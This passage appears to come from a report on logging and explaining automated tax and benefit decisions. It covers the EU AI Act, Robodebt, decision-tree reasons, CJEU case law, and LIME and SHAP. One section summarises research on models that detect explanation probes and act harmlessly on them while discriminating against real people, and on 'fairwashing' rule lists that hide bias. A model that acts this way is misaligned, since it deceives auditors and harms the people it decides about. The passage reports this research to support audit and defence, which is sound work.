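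An authority running a benefits system could comply with Article 12 and still fail all three standards, because the article does not require logs to contain enough data to recompute a decision, a legal source for each step, or a record of what officials did.

The provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an agency asks a claimant for its money back a year later, it could already have lawfully deleted the log.

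The Act's duties apply to few of the systems that determine what people owe or receive. AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk, but the Act leaves out tax administration. According to its preamble, programs that only carry out rules written by people do not count as AI.

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for benefits, to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date.

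Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems already in use on the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers older systems intended for public authorities, which the 2024 version of the Act gave until 2 August 2030 to comply.

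### Four logs with something missing

Suppose a benefit pays 600 euros a month, minus 40 cents for every euro of monthly income above 1,000 euros. A claimant's income for March is missing, so the program uses her monthly average from last year, 1,400 euros, and pays her 440 euros. The log lists an income of 1,400 euros, the threshold, the rate, the clause each rule is based on and the result.

This log meets the replay standard, since the same inputs will give 440 euros again. It fails the procedural standard because it doesn't show that the program supplied the income figure. It also fails the legal standard because it cites no provision that allows the agency to use an average. If the claimant actually earned 900 euros in March, she has lost 160 euros and could not learn why from the log. Marking the figure as a default would fix the procedural failure, but it would fix the legal one only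 if such a provision exists.

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar step. When people did not supply details of their fortnightly pay, it spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated debts from the averages. The government later agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 wrongly raised debts, according to Andrews, and a royal commission found the scheme unlawful. Replaying the calculations would have reproduced the same debts, but a compulsory field for the legal basis of the averaging would at least have required someone to state one.

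Even an entry such as "no payslip received" needs a source. McMillan warned that officials tend to believe a system that shows no letter arrived, when the record may be missing because of a mistake in entering or retrieving data.

Now suppose the claimant did earn 1,400 euros in March. In May, parliament raises the threshold to 1,200 euros, retroactive to 1 January, which entitles her to 520 euros for March instead of 440. The log of the original decision identifies the rules only as those that apply to March. A replay in June would use the new threshold and return 520 euros, so the log fails the replay standard although nobody made a mistake. If the log had identified the program version and its parameters, the replay would have returned 440 euros.

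The log still meets the legal standard for the day of the decision, and the procedural standard if it covers everyone who acted. But it can't justify the amount she should receive now. For that, the agency has to make a second decision under the amending law, with its own log and a link to the first. If the agency overwrote the March entry with 520 euros, it would pay the right amount but destroy the record of its first decision.

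In a third case, the program calculates 440 euros and an official changes the amount to 300 without giving a reason. The log contains both amounts, the official's name and the time. Replay confirms the 440 euros. It can produce the 300 only if somebody enters the override as an input, which doesn't show whether the official was right. The log meets the procedural standard only minimally, by recording the official's action. Under the Ombudsman's guide, it should also include the official's reasoning.

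The log fails the legal standard because it doesn't name the power the official used. This can also affect the claimant's appeal, because she may not know which route is open to her without the legal basis for replacing the program's decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a later version of the advice on legislation, tells officials to consider whether people can seek a review of the merits of a replacement decision.

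The last log omits the risk score that prompted the check. A risk model gives the claimant's file a high score, so an official asks for her payslips, finds an income of 1,700 euros and reduces the payment to 320 euros. The log starts with the payslips. The amount is correct and the log meets the replay and legal standards, but it fails the procedural standard because nobody would have asked for the payslips without the score.

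The omission doesn't change what she is owed, and French courts likewise treat the selection of a file separately from the final decision. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the model mostly selects poor households for checks, because the logs would not connect the scores with the people checked. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that incomplete records can direct attention to the wrong part of a process. A reader of this log might well assume that the official had chosen the file on a hunch.

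### The cost of recording more

Citron expected audit trails to cost some money to build but little to run. Cobbe and colleagues, writing about whole machine-learning processes, warn that recording everything would take vast amounts of storage. Even a program of written rules can produce very large logs. The 2018 French income tax program had about 130,000 instructions after Mlang simplified it, so full traces for 37 million households would contain about 4.8 trillion steps a year.

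Replay makes most of that storage unnecessary. If the tax authority keeps each household's inputs, the settings of each run and one copy of each program version, it can regenerate the trace of any household that disputes its bill. It also needs to store the links from rules to legal clauses only once per version. This works only while the authority can still run its old programs, and keeping them running will take some effort with a language as old as M.

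Nobody can regenerate a missing record of what people did. If an official gave no reason for an override at the time, any later account will rely on memory. An authority that wants to store less should therefore drop stored traces before records of human actions.

Those records are also the most sensitive. They can include superseded income figures, an official's doubts about a claimant's honesty and risk scores that turned out to be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such material may interest police and surveillance programmes, and that people who are already vulnerable face the greatest risk. A mistaken fraud flag could count against a claimant for as long as the log is kept. Deleting the log early protects her from that, but it also removes her evidence if the agency reopens the case. A reasonable minimum is to keep the log for as long as either side can challenge the decision,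 which for many benefits is longer than six months.

A log can also be too large to use. Cobbe and colleagues describe how reviewers can end up with too much material to sift through, which hides the process as effectively as keeping no records.

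## Why a complete log is not yet an explanation

The home seller with 700 days of residence could receive a log that meets all three standards and still not see why she got no exclusion. Her trace lists nine values in the order the program calculated them. The 700 days decided the result, but the trace doesn't distinguish that figure from the 1,500 days of ownership or the $250,000 cap, neither of which affected it.

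A trace describes a single run of a program. To answer "why me?", somebody has to compare that run with others that never took place, such as the same sale after a longer stay in the house. The log doesn't contain those runs, so somebody has to work them out from the rules.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give exact definitions of two kinds of answer. A minimal sufficient reason answers the question "why?". It is a set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are, and that loses this guarantee if anyone takes a fact out of it. If κ is the rule the program follows, v the person's facts and c the result, a set of facts X is sufficient when:

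```
for every x:  if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X,  then κ(x) = c
```

Here x stands for any possible combination of facts. In the seller's case, X contains only the fact that she lived in the home for 700 days. Any single owner who lived in the home for 700 days gets an exclusion of zero, no matter how long she owned it or how large her gain was. The program tested how long the seller owned the home, but that figure is irrelevant to the refusal.

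A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this result and not another?". It is a minimal set of facts Y that could change the result if they were different and everything else stayed the same:

```
for some x:  xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y,  and κ(x) ≠ c
```

For the seller, Y also contains only the days of residence. If she had lived there 30 more days, she could have excluded $250,000.

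The two answers differ when a claim fails two requirements. Suppose another seller owned her home for 700 days and lived in it for 700 days. Either figure alone guarantees an exclusion of zero, so she has two minimal sufficient reasons. But she has only one contrastive explanation, which contains both figures, because correcting only one would still leave her with no exclusion. A notice that mentioned only the ownership period would be true, but if she then found a deed that proved 760 days of ownership and appealed, she would lose again because she hadn't lived in the home long enough.

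The answer also depends on which other result the person has in mind. A seller with 800 days of residence might ask why she can exclude only $250,000 of her $310,000 gain. The reason is the cap in paragraph (b)(1), which is a rule rather than a fact about her. *Catala* notes that French family benefits had no income cap until a 2015 reform lowered the amount for wealthy households. A family that asked why the reform had reduced its payment would need a comparison of the two versions of the law, but the log of either decision would contain only one of them.

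Both definitions cover only the rules in the program. Section 121(c) of the tax code allows a reduced exclusion to some sellers who moved because of a new job or poor health. A program that left out this provision would treat 700 days as a sufficient reason for refusing any exclusion, even to a seller who had moved for work.

An authority can support a contrastive statement by running the program again with that fact changed. A sufficient reason is harder to establish because it must hold for every combination of the other facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and the French income tax program has thousands of variables. For large programs, somebody therefore has to analyse the rules instead of testing every combination, which is easy for some kinds of program and very hard for others.

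### Conditions that make no difference

Decision trees are one of the easy kinds of model to interpret. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. People often treat the path through the tree as the explanation. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop the standard methods for learning trees from data, gave them "an A+" for interpretability.

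Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show the problem with a tree that has only two questions:

```
Is A true?
  yes → result 1
  no  → Is B true?
          yes → result 1
          no  → result 0
```

If A is false and B is true, the path is "A false, B true". But anyone for whom B is true gets result 1, whether A is true or false.

Suppose the tree is used to decide who gets a free bus pass, where A means "aged 65 or over" and B means "has a disability". If the notice simply copied the path, a disabled woman of 40 would read that she qualifies because she is under 65 and has a disability. She might reasonably conclude that she will lose her pass at 65.

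Asking about disability first would fix her notice, but a pensioner without a disability would then read that he qualifies because he is 65 or over and not disabled. Izza and colleagues proved in 2022 that no ordering avoids this. Take a rule that grants a benefit to anyone who meets at least one of m conditions. Whichever condition a tree tests first, a "yes" grants the benefit and a "no" leaves the same kind of rule with one condition fewer. Somebody who meets only the last condition therefore has a path with m conditions, of which m − 1 are irrelevant. The proof applies to trees that people write and to trees that a program learns.

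To measure how often this happens in learned trees, the researchers ran two tree-learning programs, Interpretable AI (IAI) and ITI, on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one irrelevant condition. Tree size alone doesn't explain this, since the researchers had limited IAI's trees to a depth of six. Even in published trees from software that looks for the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of paths had irrelevant conditions.

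One published decision tree predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path tests all three facts, but his age and prior offences already guarantee the prediction. An explanation that mentioned his clean juvenile record would wrongly suggest that it affected the result. In a much deeper tree, which the ITI algorithm learned from thyroid data, five or six facts were enough to guarantee the prediction of a path of length 40.

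Izza and colleagues also report that in some trees, paths with irrelevant conditions covered up to 98% of all possible inputs. That figure gives every possible combination of facts equal weight, including combinations that no real person has. They did not test tax or benefit rules, and it is still unknown how often real notices would contain irrelevant conditions.

Removing the irrelevant conditions is quick. The program drops each condition on the path in turn and checks whether someone who meets the remaining ones could get a different result. If so, it puts the condition back. For the bus pass, it would drop "under 65" and keep "has a disability". On average, this took 0.06 seconds for a whole IAI tree and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree. No more conditions can be removed from the resulting reason, but a shorter reason made of other facts may exist. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which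 means no known method is fast in every case.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

European law also distinguishes between a record and an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a contract for 10 euros a month. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

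An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the company had done its duty. The customer went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check her own. Together, these items would be close to a decision log with enough material to test it.

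The Court of Justice took a different approach, ruling that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59, as summarised in Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation, but it did not make this compulsory.

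The word "actually" matters as much as the demand for brevity. A general description of how credit scores work would be easy to read, but it would not tell the customer what happened to her data. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, also concludes that abstract explanations and general principles are not enough.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets allowed it to withhold more information. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's law generally excluded access when a trade secret was involved, and the court held that national law cannot do this. The ruling could help people whose benefits depend on software that an agency bought from a private supplier, because the supplier could no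 longer block access just by claiming secrecy.

The judgment applies to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the high-risk rules it depends on do not yet apply to benefits systems.

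The two rights therefore leave different gaps. If a program with written rules refuses a benefit and no official takes part, the claimant can rely on the GDPR but not on Article 86, because the Act does not treat such a program as AI. If an official refuses the benefit after consulting a learned model, Article 86 may help where the GDPR does not. If a model picks a taxpayer for an audit, probably neither right helps, since an official confirms the choice and the Act leaves tax administration out of the high-risk category.

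### Obstacles in French taxes and benefits

French public bodies must give people who ask a list of the operations the program carried out, but the EU Court of Justice does not accept a list of every step as an explanation. An authority that provided only this list might therefore comply with French law and still breach EU law.

The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that since 2019 tax notices have informed people that an algorithm calculates their tax and directed them to an explanation. The tax authority has also published its algorithms for income tax and local taxes. But the published rules cover every household, so a taxpayer still has to find out which ones determined her own bill.

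A program can explain a result to a taxpayer only if it can connect that result to a legal reason. The M code for French income tax mostly lacks those connections. *Catala*, the 2022 paper in the French computing bulletin, reports that the American income tax calculation still relied on a program written in the assembly language of a 1960s computer. Assembly language specifies individual machine operations, so a trace of that program would be even harder to connect to the law than a trace of the M code.

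The law itself can be hard to summarise. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, describe French housing benefits as the accumulated result of many reforms, with separate schemes that date from 1945, 1971 and 1977. They set out to find unnoticed choices that programmers had made in implementing these benefits, which an authority cannot explain until someone identifies them.

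Explanations in ordinary language would also create an organisational problem, because someone would have to revise them whenever the lawyers' specification or the programmers' code changed. Catala's single file for both would reduce this work, but a text written for lawyers would still have to be rewritten for claimants.

Much of a tax bill is also arithmetic, in which almost every figure affects the total, so dropping irrelevant facts shortens the explanation of an amount much less than the explanation of a refusal. *Tax Knowledge Graph for a Smarter and More Personalized TurboTax* (2020) describes how TurboTax, the American tax software, explains amounts in steps. The software stores the calculation as a graph that connects each value to the values it came from. A feature called Explain Why first describes only the last step, for example how line 20 follows from lines 16 and 19. The user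 can then ask where line 19 came from, and can trace the whole calculation back this way.

### Whether people understand the explanations

There is little direct evidence that taxpayers or claimants understand explanations of this kind. Izza and colleagues measured how many conditions they could remove, assuming that shorter explanations are easier to follow, but did not test the explanations on readers. The paper on TurboTax credits Explain Why with raising users' "delight and confidence", but users can be confident about a tax return that is wrong. The law graduates who read Catala's code were judging the code, not an explanation of a decision.

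Related research often examines people's attitudes. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi study how transparency affects public support for algorithmic decisions. Barot's *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (2024) concludes a series on decision-support systems for the French data-protection regulator's research lab. The series treats misplaced trust in a system and the opacity of its suggestions as two obstacles to human oversight. An explanation that made officials trust a wrong result would increase misplaced trust.

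A better test of a tax or benefits notice would be whether people can use it to find a mistake. Researchers could put a wrong figure in some notices, give one group the full trace and another a short explanation, and count how many people in each group find the error and know how to dispute it. This would also show whether a short explanation makes people less likely to notice errors in the facts it leaves out.

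### Keeping the log behind the notice

A short explanation hides choices, because someone has to decide what to leave out. The ownership figure was irrelevant to the seller's refusal, but if she proves that she lived in the house for 740 days, it will matter to her next result. A court may also want to see that an official considered every relevant fact, including those that did not affect the outcome. Neither need is a reason to send everyone the full trace. The authority can keep the log and connect each sentence of the notice to the entries that support it:

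| Sentence in the seller's notice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| You lived in the home for 700 days in the five years before the sale. | The day count, the dates behind it, and who entered them |
| The law requires two years, which counts as 730 days. | Section 121(a), Treasury regulation 1.121-1(c)(1), and the line of code for the test |
| You therefore cannot exclude any of your gain. | The failed residence test and the exclusion of $0 |
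| With 30 more days, you could have excluded $250,000. | A second run of the same program version with 730 days |

The last sentence needs its own record, because the log of the original decision contains no run with 730 days. The authority should store the extra run and label it as hypothetical, so that nobody mistakes it for a decision.

These connections let a reader check that each sentence is true, but they don't reveal what the notice omits. For one path of length ten in a tree learned from insurance data, Izza and colleagues found 39 minimal sufficient reasons, all correct and each containing two to four facts. An agency that could choose freely among them would be tempted to print the one least likely to provoke a complaint. If one reason included a claimant's nationality and another only her income and address, she would have good grounds for wanting to see both.

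Authorities can limit this freedom by deciding in advance how to select reasons. For refusals, a sensible rule would be to list every legal condition the person failed. From such a list, the seller who failed two tests would have known that a new deed was not enough. When a program finds too many reasons to print, the log should record all of them and the rule used to choose the one in the notice. An auditor could then check whether the agency consistently leaves out the same kind of fact.

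## Black-box models and explanations made after the decision

A tax authority can log a black-box model as completely as it can log a program of written rules. Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain*, trained a small neural network to predict fraud in Buenos Aires's turnover tax. The network takes seven facts about a taxpayer, such as whether declared sales look too low for the company's labour costs, and passes them through three layers of 20, 15 and 10 units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. A full log of one prediction would contain the seven facts, 45 intermediate numbers and the final probability. Anyone with this log and the network's roughly 900 weights could redo the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

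Engineers call running a trained model on a new case "inference", so a record of this kind is an inference log. It can meet the replay standard, and also the procedural standard if the authority records what its staff did with the score. It cannot meet the legal standard, because the model's individual steps have no legal source, even if a law authorises the use of the model as a whole. In the home seller's trace, the line recording that she failed the residence test corresponds to section 121(a), but if the seventh unit in the network's second layer has the value 0.37, no statute defines what that value means or what should follow from it.

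To give reasons for a black-box model's output, the authority needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run. The explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. Most of these methods rerun the model on altered inputs, so they need the exact version that produced the original output.

### How the methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the black box with a simple model that only has to be right near one case. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs by making this sum as small as possible:

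```
Σ  π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²      over all altered copies z
```

Here f(z) is the black box's output for a copy, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and a limit on the number of facts in g keeps it short.

For one taxpayer in the Buenos Aires data, the network estimated a 51% probability of fraud. LIME attributed this mainly to a mismatch between labour costs and net sales, and to the filing of form F931, which indicates that the business has employees. Having employees may help to predict fraud, but it is legal and could not justify a penalty. Górski and colleagues distinguish more generally between an explanation, which shows how a system got from its data to its output, and a justification, which shows that the law supports the decision.

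LIME has been useful for finding bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. They also acknowledged that a linear model may fit badly if the black box behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result. A tax notice could also include this measurement.

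Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP the members are the facts about a person, and the winnings are the difference between that person's score and the average score in a reference group. The share of fact i is:

```
φᵢ =   Σ     |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)!  / |F|!  ·  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
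     S ⊆ F∖{i}
```

F is the set of all the facts, and S is any set of them that leaves out fact i. The value v(S) is the average output when the program fixes the facts in S at the person's own values and lets the others vary as they do in the reference group. The square bracket is the change in that average when the program also fixes fact i. The fraction in front averages this change over every order in which the program could fix the facts.

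A counterfactual explanation, the practical counterpart of the contrastive explanation, describes a case in which some facts are changed and the result is different. A program found three for the same Buenos Aires taxpayer. In one, the only change was that the tax office no longer knew whether the business had deducted too much, and the network predicted no fraud. A taxpayer whose deductions were known to be in order therefore looked more suspicious than one whose deductions were unknown. The authority can confirm that a counterfactual is accurate by running the model on the changed facts, but the counterfactual doesn't explain why the result differs.

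Other methods produce rules. An anchor is a set of conditions under which changing the other facts almost never changes the output. It resembles a minimal sufficient reason, except that the program tests the rule on a sample of altered cases and does not prove it for all of them. The anchor for the Buenos Aires taxpayer contained five of the seven facts. A surrogate tree is a decision tree that a program fits to the black box's outputs over many cases, and the person's path through the tree serves as the explanation. Language models can also write explanations in prose, but Rystrøm and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the text reflects the basis of a decision.

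### A late return from a cash business

Suppose a model flags a tax return only if it is late and comes from a cash business. In the reference group, 10% of businesses file late and 80% are cash businesses, and neither fact makes the other more likely. The model therefore flags 8% of the group. It flags a restaurant that filed late, which gives the restaurant a score of 1 against an average of 0.08. SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.92 between the two facts, and with two facts there are only two orders to average:

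| Order | Movement due to lateness | Movement due to cash |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness first | from 0.08 to 0.80: 0.72 | from 0.80 to 1: 0.20 |
| Cash first | from 0.10 to 1: 0.90 | from 0.08 to 0.10: 0.02 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.11 |

An owner who received a notice based on these figures would read that lateness counted about seven times as much as cash. If the percentages were swapped, so that 80% of the group filed late and 10% were cash businesses, lateness would get 0.11 and cash 0.81, although the rule, the restaurant and the decision would be the same. The authority could also compare the restaurant only with other restaurants. If all of those were cash businesses and 10% filed late, lateness would get 0.90 and cash would get zero, and a notice that listed only the facts with a share above zero would omit half of the rule.

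The SHAP shares are calculated correctly. They measure how much each fact sets this return apart from the rest of the group, so the rarer fact gets the larger share. The owner probably wants to know which facts the flag depended on, and it depended on both equally. Two counterfactuals would be more informative for her. The model would not have flagged her if she had filed on time, or if her business had not been a cash business. She can act on the first by filing on time next year.

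A fitted rule can mislead her in a different way. In the original group, the rule "flag every late return" matches the model on 98% of businesses, because the two differ only on the 2% that file late and are not cash businesses. The authority could truthfully report 98% agreement even though the rule leaves out a necessary condition. But even the rule "flag nobody" matches the model on 92%. Selection models usually flag few people, so overall agreement means little unless the authority also reports agreement on the flagged cases alone.

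### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods of explaining the same predictions: LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. One of their four datasets covered 4,937 American defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for the risk of reoffending. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from seven facts whether a defendant's score was high or low. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts by importance were negatively correlated for several defendants, so facts near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

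Agreement between the methods varied with the type of data. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of the image in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. On the tabular data, the methods' explanations differed at least as much for the neural network as for a logistic regression.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME's numbers are the coefficients of a simpler model that imitates the original near one case, while SHAP's divide up the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. But a notice has room for one main reason, and somebody has to choose it. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements in their own work. In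 a second study, practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. As with the choice among several sufficient reasons, the authority should choose a method in advance and log it.

### Models and rules built to mislead

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built discriminatory models that looked harmless in explanations produced by LIME and SHAP. On two datasets about crime, the models decided on race alone, and on a dataset of German borrowers they decided on gender alone. LIME and SHAP create altered copies of a person's data, and many of these copies combine facts in ways that real people's data do not, so a second model can learn to recognise them. The deceptive program applied the discriminatory rule to real people, and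 applied a harmless rule to the copies, based on a fact unrelated to race or gender.

LIME ranked the decoy first in every test case on the two crime datasets and in 91% of cases on the German one. SHAP failed to rank race or gender first in 84% of the COMPAS cases, 85% of the German cases and all of the cases in the other crime dataset. It did somewhat better when the harmless rule used two decoys, failing to rank race first in 67% and 71% of cases on the crime datasets. The program that deceived SHAP gave the same decision as the original discriminatory rule for only 75% to 91% of real people, whereas the program that deceived LIME matched it every time.

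These figures show what a dishonest developer can achieve, but they don't measure how often models built honestly produce misleading explanations. An authority that buys its model from a private supplier has the most reason to worry, particularly if the supplier lets it submit test cases but not read the program. The discrimination remains visible in the decisions, so someone with a log of real cases could find it by comparing outcomes across groups.

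Rules fitted to a black box's predictions can be abused in a similar way. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) describe LaundryML, a program they wrote to search for short lists of rules that imitate a black box but look fairer than it is. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction. A model that predicted income from American census data had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. On records of offenders in Florida, the black box had a gap by race of 17 points, while the list had a gap of 8 points and agreed with the black box on 74.8% of people.

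LaundryML was even more effective against individual complaints, where a rule only has to give one person's result correctly. The researchers tested it on 2,634 women who had received the income model's unfavourable prediction and whose closest matches in the data showed that the model favoured one sex. For each woman, LaundryML could find a rule list that produced her actual result and had no gap between men and women among those matches. If each woman received only her own list, none would learn about the 13-point gap. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such rules can also fit people outside the group they were made for, and even other black-box models. A rule that correctly gives one taxpayer's result is therefore weak evidence that the model used a similar rule.

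### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva, who worked on the proofs about decision trees with Izza, also criticises SHAP in cases where nobody has tampered with anything. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes-or-no facts:

| First fact | Second fact | Output |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 |
| true | false | 1 |
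| false | true | 1.5 |
| false | false | −0.5 |

In a case where both facts are true, the first guarantees an output of 1 whether or not the second is true. Yet SHAP gives the first fact a share of 0 and the second a share of 0.25. The first fact's share is 0 because two changes cancel out. Fixing it before the second fact raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.

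The numbers that cause this, 1.5 and −0.5, come from cases where the first fact is false, so they are irrelevant to this case. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), anyone who can choose the outputs for such irrelevant cases can change the SHAP scores as they wish. Létoffé and colleagues construct smooth models with the same problem, so the flaw does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

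They propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing what it divides. They set v(S) to 1 if the facts in S guarantee the result and 0 otherwise. For the late restaurant, neither fact alone guarantees the flag but both together do, so lateness and cash get 0.5 each, whatever the reference group looks like. This is much closer to what the owner wants to know. For complex models, though, their tool can only use a sample of cases to check whether a set of facts guarantees the result, so it loses the certainty that makes the idea attractive.

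Létoffé and colleagues also compared their tool's five top-ranked facts with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, but that is too strong for the simplest models. The comparison treats their tool's scores as correct, so it measures how far the tools differ, not how often SHAP is wrong.

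The case for SHAP is that it is the only method of dividing up a score that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the full difference from the average. A missing fact must get no share. If a model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that fact's share must not fall. Lundberg and Lee derived this result from earlier work in game theory, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out a full proof. Critics dispute the choice of v(S), not the result, because the proof holds for any v(S) used in the formula.

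Even researchers who use SHAP disagree about how to define v(S). Suppose a model looks only at lateness, and cash businesses file late more often than others. If the program lets the facts vary together as they do in real data, knowing that a business takes cash raises its expected score, so cash gets a share although the model never reads it. If the program varies each fact independently, cash gets nothing, but the program must run the model on combinations of facts that may rarely occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes experts on both sides of this choice and recommends that anyone who reports Shapley values name the version they used. For a tax notice, the independent version seems safer because it never attributes part of a taxpayer's score to a fact the model ignored.

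The calculation adds further uncertainty because programs usually estimate the result from samples. An exact result requires averaging over every combination of facts, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as NP-hard in general. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) attributes differing explanations of the same case to this sampling, to the choice of reference data and to randomness in training the model. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks, which can limit the sampling error, but someone still has to choose the reference group and the version of v(S). An authority that sends out SHAP explanations should therefore record both choices in its log.

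### A test on tax fraud data

Górski and colleagues tested these methods on tax decisions. The Buenos Aires authority gave them 6,465 cases, 612 of them fraudulent. Many cases had identical facts but different outcomes, so no model could have told them apart. The team generated 1,300 artificial cases with similar patterns, trained its models on most of them and used the rest for testing. Two team members, both with legal backgrounds, then rated each method on how easily a taxpayer could understand the output and use it to contest a result.

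LIME got the best ratings of the post-hoc methods, but the team judged it not quite comprehensible enough for direct use in tax decisions. The lawyers couldn't understand the raw outputs until their technical colleagues described them in ordinary language. Even these descriptions could be wrong. The one for the surrogate tree follows a path for a taxpayer who had declared the correct proportional share and whose data on one labour-cost test were missing, but the paper's table of facts for that taxpayer contradicts both points.

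The study has two large gaps. No taxpayers took part, and the team did not test whether the explanations were faithful. One reason the team gave for omitting this test was that tax disputes are adversarial, so the test would have to account for deliberate manipulation, and research on that is at an early stage.

A readable model, a list of if-then rules with a probability for each, got the highest ratings, but it was right in only 31% of test cases and classed 132 of 150 honest cases as fraud. Its last rule gives a 98.1% probability of fraud to anyone who meets none of the earlier conditions, although most of those conditions are warning signs. A taxpayer could easily understand this list, which would help her see that the authority should not be using it.

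### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her first objection, as Slack and colleagues summarise it, is that post-hoc explanations need not be faithful to the underlying model and present correlations instead of the original computation. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would either be as complicated as the black box or be a readable model that could replace it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented the explanation method LIME, largely accept this point.

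This objection applies fully to imitations of the model, such as LIME, surrogate trees and fitted rule lists, but only partly to counterfactuals. The statement that the model would not have flagged the restaurant if it had filed on time is incomplete, but anyone who can run the model can verify it.

The argument also depends on the stakes. Someone who appeals on the basis of a wrong explanation will argue against a reason that did not decide her case, and that alone may make her lose. This is a serious objection to using black boxes in assessment, but a weaker one to using them in selection, which cannot change a tax bill by itself. Górski and colleagues therefore see no automatic duty to use a readable model for a tool that only helps officials choose cases.

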